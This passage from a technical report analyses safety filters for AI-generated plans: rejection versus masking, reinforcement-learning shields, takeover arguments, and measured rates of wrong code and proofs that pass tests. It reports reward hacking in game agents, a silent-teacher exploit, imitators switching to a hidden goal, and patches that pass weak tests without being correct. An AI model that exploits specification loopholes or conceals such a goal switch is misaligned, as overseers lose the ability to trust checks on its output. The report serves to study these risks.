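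The idea comes from Vyas and colleagues' work on copyright. They split the training data so that each work appears in only one half, train a model on each half, and make each output's probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. A memorised passage is likely under one model and very unlikely under the other, so the combined model almost never produces it. They also tested their draw-and-check algorithm by adding many copies of two pictures to a training set of small images. The check rejected 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 sampled images copied either picture.

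In that test, they could prove only a far weaker limit, about 2⁵⁰¹ times the probability under a model that had never seen the picture. This may still be useful for copyright, because they estimate that such a model would produce a given picture by accident with a probability of around one in 2⁷⁶⁸⁰. Harmful plans are probably far more likely than that under a base distribution, so a useful limit for them needs a much smaller factor.

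*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and proposes a version that always answers. If all R rounds fail, this version returns one of the rejected outputs, chosen by a rule meant to reduce the influence of malicious models. This adds (1 − Z)ᴿ times the risk of that forced answer to the bound. The paper treats the extra term as negligible, which it is when R is large. But the bound also assumes that R is no larger than the number of models. With five models, five rounds and Z = 10%, the system would force an answer 59% of the time, so the bound would depend more on the safety of the forced answer than on anything else.

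### Masking unsafe options at each step

Rejection throws away a whole plan because of one bad step. Masking can save computing time by building the plan step by step, removing every option that can't lead to an acceptable plan, and rescaling the probabilities of the remaining options. Like rejection, it returns only acceptable plans, but it gives them different probabilities than rejection does.

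Suppose a plan starts with branch A or branch B, each with probability 50%. The verifier accepts 1% of the continuations of A and all continuations of B, so the acceptance rate a is 50.5%. Rejection makes every accepted plan 1/0.505 ≈ 1.98 times as likely as before. Masking keeps both branches at the first step, since each has at least one acceptable continuation. If the system samples A, masking removes 99% of the continuations and makes the others 100 times as likely.

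| | Base distribution | Whole-plan rejection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of branch A | 50% | 0.99% | 50% |
| Multiplier for accepted plans in A | 1 | 1.98 | 100 |
| Multiplier for accepted plans in B | 1 | 1.98 | 1 |

If loophole plans have a total base probability of 0.01% and all of them are in A, rejection raises the risk to about 0.02% and masking raises it to 1%. If they are all in B, masking leaves the risk at 0.01%, while rejection still raises it to about 0.02%. People who don't know where the loopholes are can only bound the risk by using the largest multiplier, which is about 50 times higher under masking.

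The gap can grow with the length of the plan, because masking rescales the remaining probabilities at every step. If masking removes half of the probability at each of 20 steps in a rare branch, a plan that remains after all 20 becomes about a million times as likely as it was. This can happen even if the verifier accepts nearly everything outside the branch, so that 1/a is close to 1.

Step-by-step sampling can reproduce the restricted distribution if it looks ahead. Let h be the probability that a partly built plan, completed at random from the base distribution, would pass the verifier. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that the right method is to multiply each option's base probability by

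(h after choosing the option) / (h before choosing it).

In the example, h is 0.505 at the start, 0.01 after A and 1 after B. The multiplier is therefore about 0.02 for choosing A and 1.98 for choosing B. An accepted continuation of A then gets a multiplier of 1/0.01, so the product of the two multipliers is 1/0.505, as under rejection. In longer plans, the intermediate values of h also cancel, leaving 1/a. Masking amounts to treating every h above zero as 1.

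Researchers have studied this distortion most closely in grammar-constrained decoding, which forces a language model to write, for example, valid computer code. In the method described in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next, and the system removes all others. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), Park, Wang and colleagues tried this with a grammar that allows 00000 and every five-digit binary string starting with 1. They asked Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, which it produces about 90% of the time without the grammar. With the grammar, only 30% of its strings ended in 1, because about half of the time the model began with 0 and the grammar then forced it to write 00000.

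*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out a similar case for a model that gives every string the same probability. The grammar allows 17 strings, so 00000 should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2. The string's base probability is 1/32, so rejection makes it 1.9 times as likely and masking makes it 16 times as likely.

Masking also needs a checker that can judge unfinished plans, so a verifier that can prove things only about complete plans can't be used for it. Even such a checker can approve an unfinished plan that has no good continuation. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which no word may have more than five letters. A model can write "a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it has no sensible way to go on.

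Computing h exactly is usually impractical because it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues start with masking and correct their estimates of h whenever a sample reveals a dead end. The estimates converge to the exact values, but this can take thousands of samples. On the database scripts, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that after 100 samples the method was still further from the correct distribution than plain masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) adds that the method is about as slow as rejection when there are many ways to fail.

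Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues propose a different correction. They start from a masked output, repeatedly cut it at a random point and write a new ending with masking, then keep the new version or return to the old one according to a rule based on the model's probabilities. Every version is valid, and the distribution moves steadily towards the correct one. However, after any fixed number of steps, a rare harmful plan could still be far too likely even if the distribution is close to correct on average, so the guarantee of 1/a needs either exact sampling or a proven limit on the remaining error.

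### Shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A shield is a separate component that blocks unsafe actions while the agent learns and acts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds shields automatically from a formal specification. According to the paper, the main drawback is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model from data instead and still guarantees safety with high confidence. Both kinds of shield protect only against harms that the specification describes.

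*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual shield as making the agent draw actions until one is safe. This is rejection sampling on single actions, so it gives the same probabilities as masking and the same distortion over a whole sequence. The paper's own shield multiplies each action's probability by the chance that the action is safe, then rescales. This would be the exact correction with h if "safe" meant that the agent would complete the entire task without a violation, but in the paper's driving example it refers only to the next step.

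Shields can look further ahead and still differ from whole-plan rejection. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute for each action the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks an action if this probability is too far above that of the safest available action. They make the comparison relative so that the shield still allows the least dangerous action when every action is dangerous. The real agent may behave much less safely than the calculation assumes.

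As a result, small risks that each pass the check can add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a total risk limit of 10%, in which such a shield allows two actions that together exceed the limit. The paper also proves that no shield can guarantee such a limit without sometimes interfering with an agent that would have stayed within it. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each containing a lever that is certain to cause harm, and the limit is 50%. An agent that would pull the lever in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, while one that would pull it in either room exceeds it. The shield observes only the agent's current room, so it can't tell the two agents apart.

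A verifier that receives the complete plan can tell them apart, because the plan states what the agent would do in each room. But the system has to write the whole plan before it acts, including its responses to whatever might happen on the way. A van's planning system can draft and discard a hundred such plans while the van is in the depot, but it can't undo a turn and sample again once the van is on the road.

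## When loopholes are rare under the base distribution

Suppose people will accept a residual risk of at most δ. Since the residual risk is μ(L)/a, a random draw from the restricted distribution stays within this limit exactly when

μ(L) ≤ δa.

With δ = 0.1% and a = 1%, the loophole mass can be at most one in 100,000. In the running example it is one in 10,000, ten times the limit.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of decision-making, illustrates the appeal of random choice with a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe. With a verifier, the pick comes from the much smaller heap of apples that pass inspection, so the risk depends on the share of rotten apples in that heap.

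### The same loopholes in a harder task

Suppose a van's planning system has a loophole mass of one in ten million. Its first task is to deliver one parcel by the evening, and the verifier accepts 10% of plans. The developers then make the task harder in stages, until the van must deliver 200 parcels by noon and the verifier accepts only one plan in a million. The loophole plans all use an ambulance lane, which makes the van fast enough for every version of the task, so their total probability doesn't change.

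| Acceptance probability | Residual risk | Largest loophole mass that keeps the risk at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 1 in a billion |

The risk rises 100,000-fold, although the base distribution produces loophole plans exactly as often as before. The harder task has removed only good plans.

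A fixed loophole mass is the worst case, because a stricter requirement can remove plans from the loophole region but can't add any. If the harder task had removed loophole plans at the same rate as other accepted plans, the risk would still be one in a million. The risk depends on whether the loophole also helps with the task. A shortcut through the ambulance lane saves time, so plans that use it still pass as the deadline gets tighter. Leaving the van's radio on overnight doesn't save time, so a plan that does this is as likely to miss the deadline as any other.

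### Narrow exploits and common side effects

Some loopholes work only if many choices fit together. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Most trading plans are far too small to crash a market. A plan that did would probably need large orders placed in the right sequence at a vulnerable moment.

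Other harms happen unless somebody takes care to avoid them. Delivery plans make noise outside bedrooms and block pavements, whoever writes them. If the specification doesn't mention these effects, a fixed share of ordinary accepted plans will have them. Let c be that share, and let N be the set of narrow exploits that the verifier accepts. If no plan is in both groups, then

residual risk = c + μ(N)/a.

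The first term doesn't grow as a shrinks, as long as harder tasks don't make the side effect more common. If c is 0.1% and μ(N) is one in ten million, the total is 0.1001% when a is 10%, and nearly all of it comes from side effects. When a is one in a million, the total is 10.1%, and nearly all of it comes from narrow exploits.

Developers can fix common side effects fairly easily, because anyone who reads a few thousand accepted plans will probably find one and can add a clause to exclude it. Developers are unlikely to find the narrow exploits while the tasks are easy.

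### Four base distributions

How much probability each kind of loophole gets depends on where the plans come from.

| Base distribution | Loopholes with little probability | Loopholes with much probability |
|---|---|---|
| uniform over action sequences | those that need many particular actions | careless side effects; shortcuts that need few particular actions |
| weighted towards short programs | those that need long, arbitrary details | simple strategies, however extreme |
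| recorded human behaviour | tricks that people seldom find or attempt | people's ordinary lapses |
| language model imitating people | elaborate tricks absent from its training data | people's ordinary lapses; simple behaviour that people would not show |

Suppose a plan is a sequence of 1,000 yes-or-no choices drawn from the uniform distribution. If a good plan has to get 30 of these choices right, about one sequence in a billion does so. An exploit that needs the same 30 choices and ten more makes up only about 0.1% of the plans that accomplish the task. But a shortcut that accomplishes the task with only 25 particular choices is 32 times as likely as the good plans, so about 97% of accepted plans will use it. The uniform distribution also leaves every choice that doesn't affect the task to chance, so its plans don't reflect the care people take to avoid bothering their neighbours.

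A distribution weighted towards short programs gives a plan a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes the plan out. An exploit can therefore coordinate many actions and still be fairly likely. If a 100-bit program generates all 1,000 binary choices in a plan, the plan's probability is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under the uniform distribution. Arbitrary details make an exploit less likely because the program has to specify them. A random 20-digit password, for example, adds about 66 bits, which lowers the probability by a factor of about 2⁶⁶.

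Recorded human behaviour is the most natural choice for a trusted base. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the assumption behind this trust, which is that teachers demonstrate whatever they leave out of their instructions. Formally, the unstated part of the reward must average at least −k over the demonstrations, for some small k. If the unstated part is never positive, its negative is a cost of the kind bounded earlier, and that cost averages at most k/a among accepted plans.

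Carey tested this idea on three computer games with deliberately faulty scores, using recordings of people playing them. Agents that learned to maximize the faulty scores found exploits in all three. In Mountain Car, where the score rewarded being far to the right, the agent stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In Video Pinball, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and kept nudging the table to keep the ball bouncing there indefinitely. In both games, agents that imitated the recorded players did better by the true measure.

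The pinball trick fits the argument that exploits are narrow and that people seldom produce them by accident. The third exploit, in Hopper, fits it less well. The faulty score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the agent leaned until it fell over, which a beginner could easily do without trying. A small set of recordings is also weak evidence about very rare events. Carey had 380 games of pinball, and a trick that players use once in 100,000 games would almost certainly not appear in them.

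The total probability of loopholes under the base distribution is plausibly small when the loopholes are narrow, people have often done similar tasks, and the specification already covers people's ordinary lapses. This also requires that nobody has tampered with the base distribution, since a generator altered to produce hidden exploits could make them arbitrarily common.

### Random plans for ambitious goals

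In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans one could write down, "weighted by length". He assumes only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He argues that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

Bensinger gives three reasons. A plan that achieves something so difficult usually has to acquire knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. It is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes potential threats. People are potential threats, and they depend on resources that the plan could use. He therefore sees the danger as lying in the plans, and it doesn't require an AI that hates people or is aware of itself.

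In this report's terms, he argues that catastrophic plans make up nearly all of the successful ones. The odds among successful plans are

(catastrophic : safe) = (odds before anyone knows the outcome) × (success rate of catastrophic plans / success rate of safe plans).

Bensinger's second reason concerns the ratio of success rates, which could be very large. Suppose catastrophic plans always succeed and safe ones succeed once in a million attempts. Learning that a plan succeeds then multiplies the odds that it is catastrophic by a million. The final odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of catastrophe if the base distribution produces one catastrophic plan for every thousand safe ones, but a million to one against if it produces one for every trillion.

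The argument therefore needs a premise about how much probability the base distribution gives to catastrophic plans. Bensinger supplies one by weighting plans by their length. To apply the conclusion to real AI systems, he adds that current machine learning is on track to produce something more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans. He extends this to systems trained to imitate people, if they become capable enough, arguing that a good predictor of people need not work like a person. In a note he concedes that neither comparison is a particularly good approximation. He argues that people's usual optimism about plans depends on the plans being weak or on human psychology, and that AI systems will not stay weak and don't share that psychology.

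Bensinger's random plan also has not passed a safety check. A verifier would reject it if the specification forbade killing people and the world model predicted the deaths. The only lethal plans left would be those that kill through something the model omits, such as an industrial by-product. His first reason still applies to these plans, because building powerful new technology can affect the world in more ways than a model is likely to cover.

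### Whether counting plans shows anything

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute a related argument by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk. Carlsmith argued that many different goals could lead an AI to scheme against people while behaving well in training, whereas a non-schemer's goals have to be fairly specific. He inferred that there are "more" schemers, and that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

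Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, so an astronomical number of functions agree with the 992 answers, and practically all of them give wrong answers elsewhere. Yet trained networks do learn to add. Networks that fail on new data aren't hard to find, though. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data and little better than chance on new data. Ordinary training, starting from the same kind of network, reached 98.5% accuracy on the new data.

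This shows that a large number of bad possibilities need not have a large total probability. It doesn't refute Bensinger's claim about his own distribution, which weights plans by length rather than equally. The criticism applies more to the step from that distribution to trained systems. Belrose and Pope also reject simplicity as a substitute for counting, because things with short descriptions are likely only if the description language gives short codes to likely things. In a similar dispute in the LessWrong comments on Bensinger's essay, one reader objected that training favours simple networks, so a random sample of all networks that perform well is the wrong comparison.

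*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the dependence on the measure with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. This probability is not defined until we specify how to draw the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

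A commenter answered that friendly minds would be rare under almost any reasonable way of sampling minds. The author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced such animals with legs many times. The selection process determines the outcome, and nobody knows how hard it is to set up one that reliably selects for not killing people.

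Verified sampling has the advantage that "random" has a clear meaning, because people choose the base distribution and the system actually draws from it. They may still not know μ(L), however. The filter also weakens the reply from arithmetic. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's post pointed out that the rarity of an ability doesn't matter once one assumes that the AI has it. Similarly, the rarity of successful plans doesn't matter once a filter keeps only plans that succeed at something very difficult. Ordinary training produces networks that add correctly, but a plan that passes such a filter may be unlike nearly everything the base distribution produces.

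Bensinger's argument gives little reason for concern about modest tasks, since he limits it to outcomes that are sufficiently hard to reach. People plan delivery routes every day, so the verifier may accept a reasonable share of their plans, and those plans are too weak to do much damage beyond ordinary mistakes. For very ambitious tasks, he gives a good reason to suspect that harm and success go together. But he doesn't establish how often a trusted base distribution would produce catastrophic plans, and Belrose and Pope don't establish that it would do so rarely enough. If the acceptance probability is one in a trillion, a loophole mass of one in a trillion would make every accepted plan a loophole, and no record of human behaviour is long enough to rule that out.

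### Imitators that allow for what people never do

Developers can't get unlimited plans from people, so in practice they would use a model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why a good imitator may still assign some probability to things no person would do.

Training an imitator to make human examples likely keeps the KL divergence KL(human‖imitator) small. This limits how much the imitator can underweight things people do, but only weakly limits the probability it gives to things they don't do. If the divergence is ε, measured with natural logarithms, the imitator can give a total probability of up to 1 − e^(−ε) to plans that no human would produce, which is about 1% for ε = 0.01. A divergence of only 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over a plan of 1,000 tokens, which raises the limit to 63%. Most of these plans would presumably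 be odd and harmless, but the limit is far too high to guarantee a loophole mass of one in a billion.

Cohen and colleagues go further for an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of human behaviour. It gives each model a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of program length, then updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes people. For any model that predicts people well, a second program can copy it until some event E first happens, then pursue a different goal as effectively as possible. The second program needs D extra bits of code to recognize E, define the goal and search for a good plan.

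Before E happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other, and the second keeps at least 2⁻ᴰ times the weight of the first. When E happens, the imitator assigns a probability of at least roughly 2⁻ᴰ to a sudden switch to the other goal, even if the people it imitates would never switch.

More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the simplest new thing that happened to someone in the past month with the simplest new thing in that person's second month of life, and note that self-driving cars still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

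The risk from verified sampling depends heavily on D. If D is 30 bits, the switch has a probability of about one in a billion. If the verifier accepts every plan with the switch but only one plan in a million overall, the risk rises to about 0.1%. If D is 300 bits, which seems easily possible for code that includes a planner, the switch's probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰ is negligible compared with any practical acceptance probability.

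Reinforcement learning is more dangerous here than random sampling. Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model, and the penalty for switching grows only in proportion to D. An agent allowed a KL divergence of 300 bits could therefore switch every time, while a random draw would almost never switch.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the theory with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. An agent played a teacher in 256-token conversations and earned more reward the more positive an automatic classifier judged the student's replies to be. The agent started from Mixtral and had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It learned to say nothing, after which the student often said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent was almost completely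 silent with the larger budget and less reliably silent with the smaller one.

If an agent with a budget of 10 nats always behaves in a certain way, the original model must already give that behaviour a probability of at least one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student's remarks with silence, so they conclude that the model overestimates simple behaviour of this kind. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether strategies with nearly the highest possible reward are usually simple. It also covers only one model and one odd reward.

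They also observe that such behaviour is fairly unlikely in direct samples from the imitator, and that the trouble comes from an agent that seeks it out. This is encouraging for plain random sampling, but a filter that accepts one plan in 22,026 also moves the distribution by 10 nats. If the specification says only that the teacher must never upset the student, a silent teacher trivially satisfies it. The share of silent teachers among the accepted ones then depends on how many talkative teachers the verifier can approve.

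### Replies and a more cautious imitator

Cohen and Hutter (2025), two members of the same team, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore imitate humans very poorly and be easy to tell from a person.

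Cohen and Hutter also answer an argument by David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, that an imitator might learn to "achieve X in the best possible way" because that is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that an imitator has to explain all of its data, and that a model in which people behave like people almost everywhere but plan perfectly in a few special contexts would be needlessly complicated.

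This is compatible with the earlier theorem, which relies on just such a complicated model, if "complicated" means improbable rather than impossible. An improbable switch is a small risk when someone samples from the imitator once, but a large one when an optimizer searches for it. The risk from verified sampling is between the two, because verification raises the switch's probability by a factor of up to 1/a.

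However, no person has had the opportunity to take control of the world with superhuman abilities, so human records contain no direct evidence of what people would do with that opportunity. The defence also covers only extinction, not lesser harms. For example, a faithful imitator of delivery drivers will park in ambulance bays as often as they do.

In reply to earlier speculation about the same kind of idealized imitator, Belrose and Pope point out that nobody can build one and argue that neural networks look nothing like it. Cohen and colleagues accept that the algorithm is unrealistic, but they regard it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning and think a problem in that model should make people wary of increasingly careful real systems. The Mixtral experiment gives this view some support, although it can't show how often a model would produce a dangerous plan.

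Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If the true model of the human is in the set, the imitator never makes any action more likely than the human would, so an action the human would never take gets a probability of zero.

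Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already shown that events that are unlikely when the human acts stay unlikely when this imitator acts, and that its requests for help rapidly become less frequent. As *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* explains, the proof assumes that the imitator gives the true model some weight from the start. The smaller this weight, the more models the imitator must keep in its set, and the more often they disagree and make it ask for help. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant possibility.

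Even an exact version wouldn't guarantee a low risk per accepted plan, because the imitator also makes good plans less likely whenever its models assign them different probabilities. The guarantee is more useful with a cap of R draws, because the risk is then at most R times the human's probability of producing a loophole, however few good plans remain.

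## Measured error rates among accepted outputs

Harmful plans that pass verification are hard to count because they cause harms that nobody wrote down. Computer programs are easier to study. A developer can sample programs from a language model until one passes a set of tests, and researchers can then apply a stricter check to the programs that passed.

This is rejection sampling with the tests as the verifier. The loophole region L contains the programs that pass the tests but are wrong, so the share of accepted programs that are wrong is μ(L)/a. For any single task, drawing more programs doesn't lower this share.

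### Resampling until the tests pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often accepted programs were wrong on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. They used each exercise's original tests as the verifier and much larger sets of tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. For each model, they used at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and at least 50 per MBPP exercise. In one exercise, the task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also wrongly rounded each number down was accepted because the original tests used only whole numbers.

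Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because their accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's unfiltered ones. These models are old, but the result still matters when choosing a base distribution. People may trust a small model because they think it is unlikely to hide anything harmful, but it may make more of the ordinary mistakes that a verifier misses.

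Stroebl and colleagues then scored each correct program as 1 and each abstention as 0, and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program. The best cap on attempts was often under ten. With a penalty of 4, it was at most five for all four models they compared, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

Extra attempts can raise the overall error rate among accepted programs even when each task's error rate is fixed, because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks soon get an accepted program and need no more attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where correct programs are rare.

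Stroebl and colleagues class 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy and 42% as hard for Llama 3.1 8B. The model writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so 3.6% of accepted programs for easy tasks are wrong, compared with 63% for hard tasks.

| Attempt | Tasks that get an accepted program on this attempt | Share of those programs that are wrong |
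|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 16% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 58% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 62% |
| all attempts, no cap | 100% | 28% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt is worth making but a third isn't. If the harm is more than about five times the benefit, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

A cap on retries can't lower the risk per returned plan for a single request, but it can lower the average risk across requests of varying difficulty, because the system abstains mostly on the hard ones. Developers who measured residual risk only on first attempts would underestimate it for a system that keeps retrying.

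### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. They gave competition problems to general-purpose Llama models and math-specialized Qwen models, and sampled up to 256 solutions per problem. An automatic check accepted a solution if its final answer was correct. Human annotators then read the reasoning and marked a solution as a false positive if it reached the correct answer despite a serious gap or error. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B listed seven steps, carried out none of the calculations, and gave the correct answer, 245.

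The largest Qwen model had a higher false positive rate on harder problem sets. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, the general-purpose models had higher rates than the specialized ones. Even the specialized Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than the general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion, so specialization mattered more than size in this comparison.

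Drawing more solutions did not remove the false positives. Most of these experiments also used a second model to choose the best-rated solution, so their rates reflect ranking as well as filtering. When Wang and colleagues instead counted a problem as solved if any solution had the correct answer, they got more correct answers but a higher rate of false positives.

GPT-4o and two large open models were poor at spotting the flawed solutions in a set of 453, which limits automatic checking of the reasoning as a remedy. Flawed reasoning is harmless if people need only the answer. The verifier does not check the reasoning, just as it does not check for unmodelled harms. Flawed reasoning became more common as the problems became harder.

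### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent tries to fix each problem by editing the project's code. The edit, called a patch, succeeds if it passes tests that the developers wrote for their own solution.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from 30 agents that were leading at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. In one task, the original test tried only passwords stored as text, so it accepted 25 patches that failed on other kinds of password, such as numbers.

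A stricter test can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the developers' own solution. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Excluding the new tests for those tasks lowers it to 15.2%.

Other audits give different rates. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches written by an early GPT-4 agent and reports that 12.75% passed but were wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 68 of 877 accepted patches (7.8%) failed when run against all of the developers' existing tests. The study also compared how the patches and the developers' solutions behaved, and found suspicious differences in 260 patches. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could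 not decide about the other 51.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged. This estimate allows for noise in the maintainers' decisions, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had merged.

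Some patches were rejected for poor style, which is not an error in the program's behaviour. Others were rejected for failing to solve the problem or for breaking other code. Breaking other code is the closest to unmodelled harm, because a patch can do what the task requires and still damage something the tests don't cover. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a related failure in Django, a web framework, where a patch produced the right output locally but omitted a change needed for later processing of web addresses. METR adds that the agents could not revise their patches after feedback, as human developers normally do, so the result may not reflect a lasting limit on their abilities.

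Wu and colleagues describe another experiment, on 449 tasks, that used tests written by a model. This is closer to what happens when no ready-made tests exist. Of the patches that passed these tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o failed tests that the experimenters had withheld.

The table below combines acceptance and error rates where both are available. For the experiment with generated tests, it assumes one patch per task. The METR row pools five models, which passed the original tests in 265 of 475 attempts. It uses METR's adjusted gap of 24.2 percentage points between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer.

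| Source of patches | Stricter standard | Acceptance probability | Loophole mass | Inflation factor | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE, the top-ranked agent | strengthened tests | 78.8% | 16.6% | 1.3 | 21% |
| live-SWE-agent, ranked second | strengthened tests | 77.4% | 12.0% | 1.3 | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | withheld tests | 51% | 11.1% | 2.0 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | withheld tests | 39% | 12.9% | 2.6 | 33% |
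| five models reviewed for METR | maintainers | 56% | 24.2% | 1.8 | 43% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o had similar loophole masses, so GPT-4o's accepted patches were wrong much more often mainly because fewer of its patches passed. The acceptance probabilities apply to finished patches. An agent may have drafted and discarded several patches before submitting one, so the inflation factor relative to the underlying language model could be larger.

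In the same experiment, the models revised their patches using the results of the generated tests. Accepted patches rose by 22 overall for each model, while wrong accepted patches rose by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. The limit of 1/a no longer applies because, unlike in independent sampling, the model can fit its next patch to the tests it has just failed. Wu and colleagues caution that these results don't show that every kind of test-guided revision makes patches worse.

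The error rate also depends heavily on the base distribution. Wu and colleagues cite a collection of 1,988 passing patches from PraPR, an older repair tool that applies simple editing rules. Only 83 were correct, so about 96% of the accepted patches were wrong. The tasks and tests differ from those in SWE-bench, so an exact comparison isn't possible. Still, the gap fits the expectation that mechanically generated candidates include far more wrong patches that pass the tests than candidates from a model trained on human work.

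Tests that are too strict can also raise the error rate among accepted patches, if they reject correct patches but still accept ones that exploit loopholes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the harder SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests enforce details that the task never mentions. Others are too weak to catch incomplete solutions. Human reviewers chose this weakness as the most common fault for 9.4% of tasks, and an AI-assisted review did so for 4.1%.

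Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. This lowers the inflation factor from 4.3 to 1.2. If the loophole mass had stayed the same, the share of wrong patches among the accepted ones would have fallen by about 70%. But the loophole mass could have risen or fallen, because better models make fewer mistakes and may also find more ways to pass a weak test.

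### Proofs against weak specifications

Stroebl and colleagues describe a proof checker as an "oracle" verifier, one that never accepts a wrong answer. This is true when the task is to prove a given theorem, but a proof about a program shows only that the program meets its specification, which may permit wrong results.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, looked for weak specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They call a specification weak if two programs can satisfy it but give different results for the same permitted input. One function in their data computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns zero passes verification, even though the correct answer for one ladder is 462.

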